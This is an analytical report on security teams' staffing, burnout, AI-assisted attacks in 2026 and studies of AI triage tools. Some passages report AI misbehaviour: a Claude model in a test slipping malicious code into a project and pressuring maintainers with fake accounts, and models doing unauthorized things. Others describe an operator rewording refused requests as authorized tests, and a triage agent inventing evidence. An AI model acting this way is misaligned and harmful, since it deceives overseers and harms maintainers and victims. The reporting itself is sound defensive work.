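CISA is an extreme case. The widest survey across employers comes from ISC2, a nonprofit that certifies security professionals. Of the more than 16,000 professionals it surveyed in 2025, 24% reported layoffs and 36% reported budget cuts, according to Channel Insider's *ISC2 Report Shows AI Excitement, Risk Worry, and Burnout* (2025). Both figures were one percentage point lower than in 2024. They don't show how many people lost their jobs. If each affected team laid off one person in twenty, for example, layoffs would have removed just over 1% of all security staff.

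During a hiring freeze, a team can't replace people who resign. In the ten-analyst example, the team loses twelve analyst-months a year for each empty post until the freeze ends, compared with a one-time loss of seven if the employer fills the post. Simon Backwell, head of information security at the British company Benefex, told ISACA that teams may already be understaffed because employers don't refill posts, which "leads to burnout and more personnel leaving".

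Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, asked 69 chief information security officers and other senior leaders what most limited their ability to fund their security priorities. They put staffing first, including headcount limits, hiring freezes and competition for experienced people. Crowley adds that funding for technology comes through faster than approval for new posts. A manager who loses an analyst may therefore find it easier to buy an AI tool than to hire a replacement, regardless of which would help more.

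### Fewer resignations in a weak job market

The resignation rate is roughly the share of staff who want to leave multiplied by the share of those who find an acceptable job. If 40% want to leave and half of them find one, 20% resign. If burnout then raises the share who want to leave to 50%, but a weak job market means only 30% of them find an acceptable job, 15% resign. The team looks more stable even though more of its members want to leave.

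Something like this may have happened in 2025. Two-thirds of respondents to ISACA's survey that year said they were more stressed than five years earlier. Yet only half said their employers had trouble retaining staff, the lowest share since ISACA began asking in 2020, according to Information Age's *Cybersecurity workforce is ageing and burning out* (2025). ISACA attributed this to the job market and wider economic uncertainty, which is reasonable, though the survey didn't test it. Employers trying to cut costs may also stop seeing resignations as a problem, and so report less trouble with retention while just as many people leave.

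Low attrition is therefore poor evidence that a team is healthy. Exhausted people who stay may get less done, which can reduce a team's capacity as much as turnover does. The same Information Age article cites a Sophos survey in which security workers lost 4.8 hours a week to stress and burnout in 2025, over 25% more than in 2024. In a 40-hour week that is 12%, the same share of capacity that the ten-analyst team lost to two departures a year. The comparison is only rough, because people can't measure their own lost hours precisely and Sophos sells security services to overstretched teams.

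A weak job market also makes each departure less likely to cause others, but perhaps only for a time. If many people are waiting for a better market, they may all leave once hiring recovers. The analysts who can still find jobs in a bad year are also likely to be the ones their team needs most.

### The workforce gap

Articles on security staffing often mention a worldwide "workforce gap", which ISC2's 2024 study put at about 4.8 million people, compared with an existing workforce of about 5.5 million. The gap is the estimated number of people organizations need to protect themselves properly, minus the number who already do the work. The estimate of need is based on survey answers, so the gap is not a count of vacancies. If a manager thinks a team of ten should have eighteen people but has money for only ten, the gap grows by eight jobs that nobody can apply for.

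How many people a team needs also depends on how closely they are supposed to look at each alert, as the staffing estimates for 4,500 alerts a day showed. Respondents with different ideas of adequate security will give different answers about staffing, and a worldwide total adds their answers together.

Critics also doubt that the main problem is a lack of candidates. If it were, vacancies would probably stay open longer. In the ISSA survey, three-quarters of respondents said the skills shortage had affected their organizations, but when Marks asked how, only 12% chose longer hiring times, the least common of twelve effects. Far more chose heavier workloads (42%) or more burnout and attrition (37%). A lack of money seems to explain at least part of the shortage. In ISC2's 2025 study, 33% said their organizations lacked the resources to staff their teams adequately, and 29% said they couldn't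 afford people with the skills they needed.

ISC2 now puts less weight on numbers. Its acting chief executive, Debra Taylor, said the 2025 data made clear that the most pressing concern "isn't headcount but skills". ISC2 sells certifications, so it benefits if employers agree. But there can easily be too many applicants for junior posts and, at the same time, too few people who can lead an investigation, especially if Information Age is right that the workforce is aging. Fewer than half of ISACA's respondents in 2025 managed anyone with less than three years' experience. A single figure for the workforce gap doesn't show whether employers lack senior people or the money to hire junior ones, and training would help much more with the first problem than the second.

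### What one departure costs

When an analyst leaves, the team first loses capacity while the post is empty. ISACA (2025) found that 38% of respondents took three to six months to fill entry-level security roles, and 39% took as long to fill more senior ones. The ten-analyst example assumed a four-month vacancy. If the vacancy lasts three to six months instead and the learning period stays the same, the team loses six to nine analyst-months per departure. Two departures a year would then take 10% to 15% of its capacity.

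Recruits also take up experienced analysts' time. If an analyst spends one day a week helping a recruit for the first six months, that adds another 1.2 analyst-months, which the analyst might otherwise have spent handling an incident or fixing noisy rules. Employers seem to be doing less to prepare people in advance. In ISACA's 2025 survey, 29% trained people from other fields for security roles, down from 41% a year earlier, although such people make up much of the workforce.

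The loss of local knowledge is harder to measure in months. A newcomer might have mistaken the drop table sales for real attacks. If the person who set up the supercomputing center's undocumented scanner had left before anyone identified it, the remaining analysts might have had to investigate it from scratch, or might have blocked it and broken its test. Good notes can preserve some of this knowledge, but people rarely write down what everyone on the team already knows.

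Knowledge like this is also why, when an analyst changes jobs, the new employer gains less than the old one loses. The analyst's general skills carry over, but knowing which of the old employer's servers produce odd traffic is useless in the new job. If two equally skilled analysts swapped jobs, both teams would be worse off for months, even though each team and the field as a whole had as many analysts as before.

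Some turnover helps. Newcomers bring methods from elsewhere and question rules that everyone else has stopped noticing. When Marks asked ISSA members what had helped or would help their careers most, 38% chose rotating through different security jobs and 29% chose working for organizations in different industries. If nobody changed jobs, staff would probably be less versatile. Replacing someone who has become too exhausted or cynical to read alerts carefully may also do less harm than the months of lost work suggest.

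### What keeps people in the job

In a 2026 survey, Crowley asked 444 people who work in security operations for the single most effective way to retain SOC staff. Meaningful work came first, at 26%, followed by career progression (24%), training (16%) and money (14%). Another 11% chose regular changes of role. Horizon3.ai, which sells automated security testing, sponsored the survey.

The order of the top factors is uncertain, because a difference of two percentage points is well within the sampling error for 444 people. Crowley calls meaningful work the leading factor for the third year in a row, but his 2025 report put career progression first. The low score for money is partly due to the wording of the question, since anyone who considered pay the second most important factor counts the same as someone who thought it didn't matter. Other surveys that asked about pay differently got very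 different results. The last of them is ISACA's *Nearly two thirds of cybersecurity pros say job stress is growing* (2024).

| Survey | What it asked | Share choosing pay | Rank of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANS, 2026 | Best way to retain SOC staff | 14% | Fourth |
| ISSA, 2026 | Main factors in job satisfaction | 35% | Joint second |
| ISSA, 2026 | Reasons for considering leaving the profession | 29% | Sixth |
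| ISACA, 2024 | Why security staff leave their jobs | 50% | Joint first |

One possible explanation is that pay and stress lead to different kinds of departure. Low pay would mostly cause job changes, because people can get more money from another security employer, while those who can't bear the stress may expect it in every security job and consider leaving the profession. In the ISACA survey, recruitment by other companies tied with pay as the most common reason for leaving. If this explanation is right, raises would help one employer keep staff whom another would often have hired, while less stressful work would do more to keep people in the field. The surveys asked different people different questions, though, so their results can only suggest this explanation.

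The IANS survey also suggests that raises matter more than salary level. Only 18% of staff whose pay had not risen intended to stay, compared with 42% of those who had received raises of 4% to 5%. Salary level was not correlated with job satisfaction. But employers tend to give raises to people who are doing well, and those people have other reasons to stay. A healthy company may also offer both raises and better working conditions. The effect of a raise alone is therefore probably smaller than the 24-percentage-point difference.

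Leaders may not realize how much their staff think they neglect retention. In Crowley's survey, 59% of the 69 leaders said that management paid close attention to the SOC's hiring and retention needs, but only 32% of the 444 practitioners agreed. The survey did not match leaders with their own staff, though Crowley writes that executives and practitioners are describing the same organization. Because there were so few leaders, the 27-point gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 39 points, even if both groups were random samples. Crowley also writes that the gap has persisted every year, but leaders first had a separate survey in 2026. The practitioners' view does seem stable, since 33% of respondents (108 of 329) said in 2025 that management paid close attention.

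All of these rankings are opinions from people who have stayed. An analyst who left for a higher salary is less likely to answer a survey about retaining analysts. To test a retention measure, a large employer could introduce it in some randomly chosen teams a year before the others and compare how many people leave in each group. A small SOC can't learn much this way, because losing one person instead of two may just be luck.

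The cost of each measure matters too. In the ten-analyst example, suppose a raise for the whole team prevents one of the two departures each year. The team gains seven analyst-months of work, but the employer also pays four months of salary that the vacancy would have saved. Counting only that work and salary, the raise pays for itself if it is below about 2.6%. A larger raise pays for itself only if lower recruitment fees, less time spent on training and the local knowledge that stays with the team make up the difference. Letting analysts spend part of the week on unfamiliar cases might cost less than a raise, but it takes time away from the alert queue, and a team with a growing backlog may feel it can't spare that time.

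## What have AI-enabled attacks added to defenders' work?

Attackers' use of AI gives security staff more intrusions to deal with, some of which move faster. AI also finds more flaws in software, and somebody has to assess and patch each one. It produces a lot of false material too, such as reports of bugs that don't exist and exploits (code that attacks through a flaw) that don't work, and people have to check it before they can dismiss it.

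Defenders dealt with all of this at once in October 2026. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reports that security professionals gave the month that name because of the number of attacks and the level of risk. *The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane* (Lake, 2026) attributes some of the month's incidents to human error and others to AI models that did things nobody had authorized, so the name covers more than attackers' use of AI. The emergency that took up the most attention began with AI tools that defenders were using.

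### Two flaws in PHP

Roughly 70% of websites whose server-side language is known use the programming language PHP. In 2024, its first outside security audit in several years found a flaw in code that nearly every web request touches. Nobody knew how to take over a server with it, and the possible fixes risked breaking existing software. Greig's *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026) reports that the few core developers who understood the code had many other responsibilities, so work on a fix stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation, the nonprofit behind the language, called the delay "a structural failure" and asked companies that run on PHP to fund its security, according to Constantin's *A structural failure* (2026). More developers might have shortened the delay, but they would still have had to agree on which existing software a fix could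 break.

In 2026 the PHP Foundation got PHP into Patch the Planet, an OpenAI program, and the security firm Calif began auditing PHP as part of it (Barnes, 2026, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*). On August 11 Calif reported two flaws that could let an outsider run code on a server. OpenAI and two other security firms found the same flaws in their own audits. Fixing them became the top priority for everyone at the foundation who worked on security, and the patches came out 71 days after Calif's report.

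The foundation had planned to publish on October 22, after giving software distributors time to prepare, but rumors began spreading on October 19. Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit working, and copies circulated after Calif deleted it. Early on October 21, one distributor, Chainguard, released the fix ahead of the others, so attackers could study it while most users still had no patch. The foundation released the patches that day. Governments and companies took websites offline while they installed them. Scribner reports dozens of sites, while Greig reports hundreds.

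The patches covered only PHP 8.2 and later, and the security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never get a patch. On October 22, Censys, a firm that scans the internet, counted more than 41 million PHP services running affected versions and about 1 million running a fixed version.

### How much exploitation followed

Attackers immediately tried to exploit the flaws, mostly without success. Dozens of experts told Greig that no attempt had succeeded by October 23 (*Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, 2026). The security vendor Sophos had reported a successful attempt but later retracted the report. A standard protection that places programs at unpredictable positions in memory blocked most of the available exploits, although researchers at the security firm VulnCheck had found a way around it.

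In *I want my Wednesday back*, the freelance developer Luitjes (2026) explains why mass attacks were difficult. The best public exploit he found needs four requests in a row to reach the same PHP process, and the attacker has to know the exact build of PHP on the server. Trying the 50 most popular builds with each of 1,000 possible process counts takes 50,000 attempts. At ten seconds each, that is almost six days of very conspicuous traffic against a single site.

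As a test, Pavur (2026), in *Observations from Running stealmybitcoin.com*, put the key to $500 of bitcoin on a PHP server and invited anyone to take it. Tens of thousands of people tried over about 26 hours, and one succeeded. Pavur concluded that attackers could exploit the server's flaws outside a laboratory, but that relatively unskilled people with AI could not do so yet. A serious attacker would probably have had better odds, because the participants kept crashing the server for one another and a $500 prize is unlikely to have drawn the most capable groups.

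The clearest confirmed attack took place on October 25. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports that a suspected China-linked group found about 19,000 firewalls with management pages open to the internet. The group narrowed these to 240 that ran a suitable version of PHP and compromised 25, including three in an environment affiliated with the US government. These firewalls all ran the same PHP version, so the group could skip much of the guessing that Luitjes described. Dream, the Israeli security firm that investigated the attack, found Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code on the attackers' infrastructure, along with nearly 40 scripts whose style suggested that AI had written them.

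The firewalls ran PHP 8.0, which the foundation's patches did not cover, so their owners needed either a fix from the manufacturer or someone with time to close the management pages. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) describes a second case, in which attackers reached password data at a European government body, again with signs of AI agents. On October 26, CISA listed the flaws as actively exploited and gave civilian federal agencies three days to fix them.

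Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, judged on October 30 that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. In December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the field had overreacted. Fast patching and a difficult exploit would both lead to few break-ins, so the low number alone doesn't show whether it had. But about 98% of the services Censys counted were still on affected versions a day after the release. If the flaws had been easy to exploit, attackers would probably have broken into many sites before patching could make much difference.

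The alarm took up staff time whether or not it was justified. Luitjes agreed that the flaws were critical and that people should patch quickly, but blamed AI security vendors for telling people they had 15 minutes. A team can fit a patch into normal hours if it has a week or two, while an emergency patch displaces other work. In the ten-analyst example, each analyst clears 36 alerts a day, so moving three of them to patching for two days would leave another 216 alerts unread.

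### What responders told Axios

Nine days after the patches, Axios published *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026), which included interviews with people whose firms help organizations under attack. Troy Bettencourt, who runs incident response at Palo Alto Networks, said demand for his team had risen by double digits in six weeks. Its subcontractors were at full capacity, and the company was moving staff over from other projects. Investigations that one consultant could once handle now required five to 20 people. Samantha Lewis, head of threat intelligence at the security firm Armadin, said her team had spent days sorting through hundreds of purported exploits, many of which didn't work.

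These accounts come from a few people at firms that sell security services, and their numbers are imprecise. "Double digits" could mean 10% or 90%. The six weeks go back to mid-September, a month before the PHP patches, so the PHP flaws can't explain the increase during most of that period. Another interviewee, Justin Timothy of GuidePoint Security, said that ransomware gangs had returned from a summer lull, so part of the increase may happen every autumn.

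The claim about team sizes probably applies only to some cases. If every investigation went from one consultant to five and took as long as before, and demand rose by 10%, total work would be five and a half times as large. No firm could cover that by moving staff between projects. If only one investigation in ten grew from one consultant to five, with the same rise in demand, the work would increase by 54%, which would still raise a team's utilization from 0.70 to 1.08. Bigger teams may also finish sooner, which would make the increase smaller.

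Other evidence from the same weeks supports part of this. A single hacker's AI agents broke into about 100 companies in a campaign that began on September 25, and many of those companies would have needed investigators. But there were so few confirmed break-ins from the PHP attacks that much of the PHP work must have come from customers who wanted to know if they were exposed, as Lewis described. Even at the software company Ivanti, which had little exposure to the flaws, the chief information security officer told Sabin he had slept less than usual that week. Case counts and hours worked from several response firms would be much better evidence than any of these accounts.

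Bettencourt called the year's workload "a continuous grind", unlike earlier surges that followed a single large attack. Some defenders expect this workload to last 12 to 18 months. A team can work overtime for two bad weeks and then recover, but a year of the same hours could cause the exhaustion that burnout scales measure. Nobody has published burnout measurements for these teams from before and after October.

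### 289 reported attacks

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online list of published reports, has the broadest public count of AI-assisted attacks. By November 17, it included 289 attacks since January 2023.

| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI did some of the attacking itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | none |
| 2024 | 27 | none |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to November 17 | 177 | 79 |

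At the same pace, 2026 would end with about 200 reports, two and a half times the number for 2025. AI ran an attack alone or semi-autonomously in 45% of the reports from 2026, up from 16% the year before. In the rest, it only assisted a person, for example by cloning an executive's voice for a scam. Such a scam might never reach a SOC.

The ledger can't show how much attacks have grown, because it counts only those that somebody noticed and wrote up. Security firms look harder for signs of AI than they did in 2024, and journalists are more likely to report them, so the count could rise even if attackers changed nothing. It also misses attacks in which nobody could tell that AI was involved. It lists 146 of the cases as confirmed, and only 57 have reports from two or more independent publishers. One entry can stand for a single phone call or for a campaign against a thousand sites, so the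 totals are a poor measure of defenders' hours of work.

### More flaws and less time

The CVE list, the public catalog of software flaws, gained about 40,000 entries in 2024 and about 48,000 in 2025, according to annual reviews by the security researcher Jerry Gamblin. The 2025 figure works out to around 130 a day. Most of these flaws don't affect any given organization, but a person or a tool has to check which ones do. The increase of about a fifth came mostly before AI models could find serious flaws by themselves, so it is a baseline for measuring their effect.

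AI has made at least some software flaws very cheap to find. *Infosecurity Magazine*'s "Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT" describes how a researcher gave a model the source code of WordPress, the website software, and told it to run up to four agents for at least six hours. The model found a flaw that let an outsider read a WordPress site's database, then spent about four more hours developing it into a way to take over the whole site. Cyber Security News puts the computing cost at about $25. The researcher said understanding and documenting the attack took him considerably longer than the model took to develop it. If this is typical, cheaper discovery will shift the delay to the people who have to understand each flaw well enough to fix it.

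Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) reports attempts to exploit the WordPress flaw on the evening of July 17, 2026, within hours of its disclosure. Widespread attacks followed less than 48 hours after the patch, according to ELLIO's *wp2shell in the wild under 48 hours from patch to mass exploitation*. Even a policy of patching within two weeks, which most British businesses lacked, would have been far too slow.

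Attackers were getting faster before they had capable AI agents. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, found that among flaws that attackers exploited, the average time from patch to exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. AI may have continued this trend, but two famous flaws from 2026 aren't enough to establish how much it has added.

Little of the early activity against WordPress went beyond a first attack on the database. ELLIO, which sells threat intelligence, recorded 241 source addresses. Of these, 190 sent an attack on the database, 33 went on to extract its structure or contents, two tried to create administrator accounts and one tried to install a backdoor. ELLIO advises SOCs not to treat these stages alike. A team that opened an urgent ticket for every probe would create a lot of extra work, mostly on attackers who never got further.

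WordPress's security team also forced automatic updates, which patched sites without waiting for their owners. In *WP2Shell WordPress Exploit Technical Analysis and Real Attack Data* (2026), Wordfence therefore expected that most sites were no longer vulnerable, despite the heavy volume of attacks. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI had made old flaws cheaper to find and exploit while defense had not sped up. The forced WordPress updates are a partial exception, and they did not require AI. Automatic updates are harder for PHP because a new version can break the software that runs on it and fixes often reach servers through distributors.

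### Exploits that don't work

When a flaw becomes public, defenders look for exploits to judge how urgent it is and to test their detection rules. According to *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026), VulnCheck's staff reviewed roughly 20,000 exploits and write-ups in 2025 and 17,800 from January to mid-August 2026, a monthly rate about 40% higher. Of those on GitHub, the code-sharing site, the share that the team accepted as valid fell from about 51% to 45%.

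The team would therefore have to check about 222 GitHub submissions to find 100 valid exploits, up from 196, or 13% more. The growth in volume added more work than the fall in quality. The most common reason for rejecting a submission was that it contained no exploit, often just an AI-written summary, and experienced staff can dismiss those very quickly. But Peterson warns that many commercial security products copy GitHub submissions into their risk ratings without checking them. A fake could then raise the priority of a flaw at thousands of organizations, whose staff have no easy way of knowing why.

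The PHP flaws led to far more fake exploits. Ten hours after the news broke, Taylor (2026) wrote in *There isn't an easy exploit for this PHP vulnerability* that GitHub already had thousands of purported exploits, none of which worked against a standard PHP server. Some relied on a second, serious flaw that the AI model had added to the test server. The person running the model would see a successful attack and publish the code in good faith. An analyst could find the problem only by reading the setup files or trying the code on a clean server, and either takes much longer than rejecting an empty page.

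Volunteers who maintain free software have a similar problem with bug reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, described it in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). About 20% of the security reports curl received in the first half of 2025 were worthless AI output, and only about 5% of all reports described a genuine flaw. Three or four people looked at each report, for half an hour to three hours. Some of them had only about three hours a week for curl, so one convincing fake could use up a volunteer's curl time for the week. In January 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for reports, to discourage people from submitting junk.

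This is one project's experience, and AI models have become much better at finding real flaws since then. More accurate reports may not reduce maintainers' workload, because a maintainer can close a false report once its claims are disproved, but a true one leads to a fix, tests and a release. PHP's small team already had a true report in 2024 and couldn't agree on what to do about it. Maintainers may also have to deal with AI agents directly. Lake reports that during a UK AI Security Institute test in July, a Claude model tried to slip malicious code into an unrelated project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainers into accepting it, but they refused.

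### Attackers get tired too

Attackers have had staffing problems too. *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (Collier, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) uses interviews and forum posts to study the people who keep criminal services running. Much of their work was tedious maintenance and customer support, and boredom and burnout led some to quit. An attacker who had to try the same break-in by hand on a thousand websites might well give up long before finishing, which protected many poorly secured sites.

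AI agents can do this repetitive work without losing interest. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in the September campaign, a hacker sent agents against more than 1,200 websites and had no further work to do once they had started. The agents breached about 100 companies for roughly $5,000 in AI usage, or about $50 per breach. More than nine in ten attempts failed, which would demoralize a person but cost this attacker very little. Another attacker's agent spent 48 hours, or six working shifts, trying to break into the coding platform OpenCode, and defenders would need several people to watch it for that long.

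The security firm CrowdStrike studied four groups of attackers that used AI agents and found that even the two with fairly simple software had broken into numerous organizations. It concluded that the main barrier to running more attacks was the budget for AI usage, not the difficulty of the engineering (Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*).

Some attackers still supervise their AI tools closely. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes an operation in which a person wrote a prompt for each victim and reviewed every step the AI took. When a model refused, the operator reworded the request to look like an authorized security test. The logs contained 8,257 messages in 133 sessions, and the campaign targeted an estimated 62 organizations. If the operator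 had spent a minute on each message, the work would have taken about 138 hours, or a little over two hours per target. Some of the attackers' tools had mixed results against security software on victims' machines, so people may have had to step in when the AI got stuck.

An operator who approves hundreds of steps a day may well become careless, as an analyst does with alerts. But an operator's mistake usually loses the group one target out of dozens, while an analyst who closes the wrong alert may let an intruder into the only network the team has to protect. Extortion also leaves people with work that these logs don't cover, such as negotiating with victims and moving the money.

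Even so, the September campaign gives an idea of the imbalance in labor. At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, the $50 of AI usage behind each successful breach would buy 15 minutes of a consultant's time. One day of a five-person investigation would cost $8,000, more than the hacker spent on AI for the whole campaign. The comparison leaves out the time the hacker spent setting up the agents, but also the roughly 1,100 failed attempts. Those can take up defenders' time too, because a team that detects one has to investigate before it can tell that the attacker didn't get in.

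## Do AI triage tools reduce the work?

Defenders can also hand repetitive work to AI. Some triage tools close or rank alerts by learning from analysts' past decisions. Others answer analysts' questions during an investigation, and the newest gather evidence themselves and draft a verdict. Studies in working SOCs have found that analysts had fewer alerts to open and spent less time on each ticket, though the savings are less certain than they appear from the headline percentages.

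### Closing alerts from past decisions

How analysts handled earlier alerts is often a good guide to how they would handle a new one. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system that uses those earlier decisions to close alerts at Sophos, whose analysts monitor other organizations' networks. Two of the three researchers work at Sophos.

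AACT assigns each new alert to a category, usually based on the rule that raised it. It looks up how often analysts investigated alerts in that category over the past one, seven and 30 days, both for the same customer and for all customers. It also looks up how often they investigated alerts about the same users and machines. A machine learning model uses these figures to estimate the probability that an analyst would investigate the new alert. If the probability is below a threshold, AACT closes the alert. Otherwise, an analyst receives it with a threat score and the main reasons for the score.

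Analysts still triage and investigate everything above the threshold, and their decisions keep the system up to date. They also check a sample of the alerts that AACT would have closed, which shows how often it is wrong and prevents it from learning only from its own output. Somebody also has to choose the threshold, and a higher one closes more alerts but misses more attacks.

Over six months, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. Turcotte and colleagues estimate a false negative rate of 1.36% from the sample, or less than one wrongly closed alert per customer per week. In all but two cases, the same security event also raised other alerts that AACT handled correctly. Both exceptions occurred because analysts had mislabeled alerts.

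The errors still add up across a large SOC. In a six-month set of 1.2 million Sophos alerts, analysts investigated 13.5%. If the same share of the 3.1 million alerts deserved investigation, AACT wrongly closed about 5,700 of them, or more than 200 a week. Nobody rechecked most of the alerts it closed, so it may have missed more than two incidents.

A 61% cut in alerts may also save much less than 61% of the work, because the alerts that are easiest to predict are probably the quickest to dismiss. In the ten-analyst example, suppose a tool closes 244 of the 400 daily alerts. If each of those would have taken an analyst the average ten minutes, utilization falls from 1.11 to 0.43. If each would have taken only two minutes, the tool saves 12% of the work and utilization falls to 0.98. Turcotte and colleagues report that customers were notified noticeably faster, but give no figure.

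This design also depends on staff keeping up with alerts. On a public dataset of simulated attacks, AACT removed 95% of alerts and missed 9% of the malicious ones. But the test assumed that analysts had correctly labeled every earlier alert within 16 minutes, which an overloaded team could not do. The tool might therefore work worst for overloaded teams, which need it most.

A ranking tool without this history can do worse than choosing at random. The model tested in *CT0* (2026) was given only the alerts' signatures and rough counts, and it ranked groups of alerts from the same collection of simulated attacks. Assuming analysts had time to review a quarter of the groups, the model's top quarter included only 6.0% of those linked to attacks. A simple ranking by number of alerts included 42.4%, and choosing at random would have included about 25%.

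### An assistant that answers questions

An analyst with an AI assistant investigates alerts as usual and asks it for help. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) studied 45 analysts at eSentire, another firm that monitors its customers' networks. From May 2023 to March 2024, the analysts could ask OpenAI's GPT-4 questions through a web page. The model had no access to the internet or the SOC's systems. An analyst who found an unfamiliar command in a log could paste it in, and the model would explain each part and point out anything suspicious. The analyst still had to do every lookup and decide whether the alert was an attack.

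The analysts submitted 3,090 usable queries over the ten months. About 31% concerned commands, 22% asked for help with writing or editing, and 11% concerned code. They rarely used the model for high-stakes decisions. *AI cybersecurity study*, from Australia's science agency CSIRO, reports that they preferred to use it for evidence and context to support their own judgment.

Use grew from four analysts in the first month to 25 in February 2024. One analyst submitted about 600 queries, while 34 of the 45 used the model only lightly. By early 2024 the group was sending more than 30 queries a day. If each saved five minutes, 30 would save two and a half hours a day, or six minutes for each of the 25 analysts active in February. Singh and colleagues did not measure the time saved or test whether the answers were correct. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so their study is better evidence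 of what analysts want help with than of how much time today's assistants could save them.

All 45 analysts had volunteered, and volunteers may like such tools more than their colleagues do. Microsoft's Security Copilot, a commercial AI assistant for security staff, has been tested in a randomized trial, which avoids this problem by deciding by chance who gets the tool. Ndichu and colleagues classify the trial as vendor or preprint evidence, separately from peer-reviewed tests with working analysts. Microsoft has also studied Copilot Guided Response, which recommends how to triage and repair incidents based on earlier threats. Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026) write in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* that Microsoft reports better triage and repair overall, but that such evaluations don't show how the tools change individual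 analysts' work.

Assistants may also help incident responders write reports, provided an analyst stays involved. Hahn and colleagues describe an experiment by Kramer and colleagues with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. When a language model wrote incident summaries alone, it often left out critical details or got facts wrong. When analysts worked with the model, the summaries took less effort and could be clearer and more consistent.

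### Agents that gather the evidence

An agent chooses and runs the searches itself. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, built one that works in a short loop:

1. A fixed query counts the events around the time of the alert and lists the most common signatures and addresses.
2. A language model reads the result and picks up to four more searches from a list. It can also write one of its own, and it chooses keywords to look for in plain-text logs.
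3. A second call to the model summarizes what the searches found.
4. A third call reads the summary and labels the alert malicious, benign or uncertain, or asks for one more round of searches.

On public data from a simulated attack, this process gave significantly more accurate verdicts than asking the same model directly. But the last step uses only the summary, so a clue missing from the summary cannot affect the verdict. In a real SOC, a person would still have to take over the malicious and uncertain cases and decide how far to trust the benign ones.

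Other designs divide the work among several agents. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which separate agents check things such as unusual logins, new accounts and file access, and another agent combines their findings. If any of them finds a reason to escalate, the alert goes to a person. Four of the seven researchers work at the security vendor Fluency Security. On recorded investigations from real SOCs, the system's false-positive rate was 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent using the same tools. It was also slower, taking about two and a half minutes for a typical alert instead of 45 seconds. The delay matters little if the agents finish before an analyst opens the ticket, but an analyst who has to wait loses some of the time saved.

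### What analysts did with an agent's drafts

The most detailed field evidence on agents comes from the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues joined. They built an agent, the Companion, that runs the series of lookups analysts there had done by hand, then drafts a report in the SOC's usual format. It can only read data. The analyst has to check the draft, decide what happened, take any action and close the ticket.

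The researchers offered the Companion to experienced analysts for the last four months of the fieldwork. At first, the analysts tried it on only three tickets in more than four weeks, because they couldn't tell whether its text reported a real lookup or something the model had made up. One of them insisted on repeating the lookups by hand. The researchers then made the Companion attach a screenshot of each page it had consulted, which let analysts confirm the evidence at a glance without redoing the work. Use of the Companion grew to 48% of the SOC's tickets over the last four weeks the researchers recorded.

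Six analysts used the Companion on the 108 tickets that the researchers examined in detail, which ran to the end of July 2026. They reused all or part of its text in 98 of the final reports (91%), but kept its verdict in only 67% of tickets and deleted its recommended action in 34. The 91% therefore measures how useful the drafts were rather than how often the Companion was right.

Much of the disagreement came from analysts' local knowledge. The Companion labeled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of these as benign. Fifteen of the 26 concerned a kind of network tunnel that looks suspicious in isolation but is ordinary on a campus where students run their own devices. The Companion had no tool that could have provided this context. In another ticket, it cited a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result, and the analyst discovered this only by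 asking where the address had come from.

The study can't show how accurate the Companion or the analysts were, because the analysts saw the Companion's draft before they reached a verdict. If both missed an attack, the records would show that they agreed.

### The 30% to 50% saving

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the Companion saved its three heaviest users 30% to 50% of their time per ticket. They recorded the time from loading a ticket into the Companion to closing it, but for tickets handled by hand they had only estimates that the analysts gave in interviews before the Companion became available.

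| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with the Companion | Analyst's estimate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | about 15 minutes, up to an hour for a novel ticket |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20 to 30 if complex |

The two figures imply that A3 saved about half the time. A2 could have saved anywhere from almost nothing to half. A5 either saved up to a third of the time on complex tickets or took more than twice as long on routine ones. All three said afterwards that the Companion saved them time. A2 estimated the saving at about half, A3 at 40%, and A5 at ten minutes per ticket. The 30% to 50% range relies heavily on these impressions.

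The comparison has biases in both directions. The recorded times include interruptions from other alerts and the ends of shifts, so the Companion's true times were probably shorter. But analysts chose which tickets to give it, and may have picked those it handled well. All the analysts had at least six months' experience in the SOC, so the result may not apply to a recruit who can't yet tell a good draft from a bad one.

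The measured saving in hours was small. If A2 and A3 would otherwise have spent 15 minutes on each ticket, the Companion saved them a combined total of about eight and a half hours on 81 tickets over three months, or less than 40 minutes a week. The total is low partly because the analysts were mostly part-time students and used the Companion on few tickets in the early weeks.

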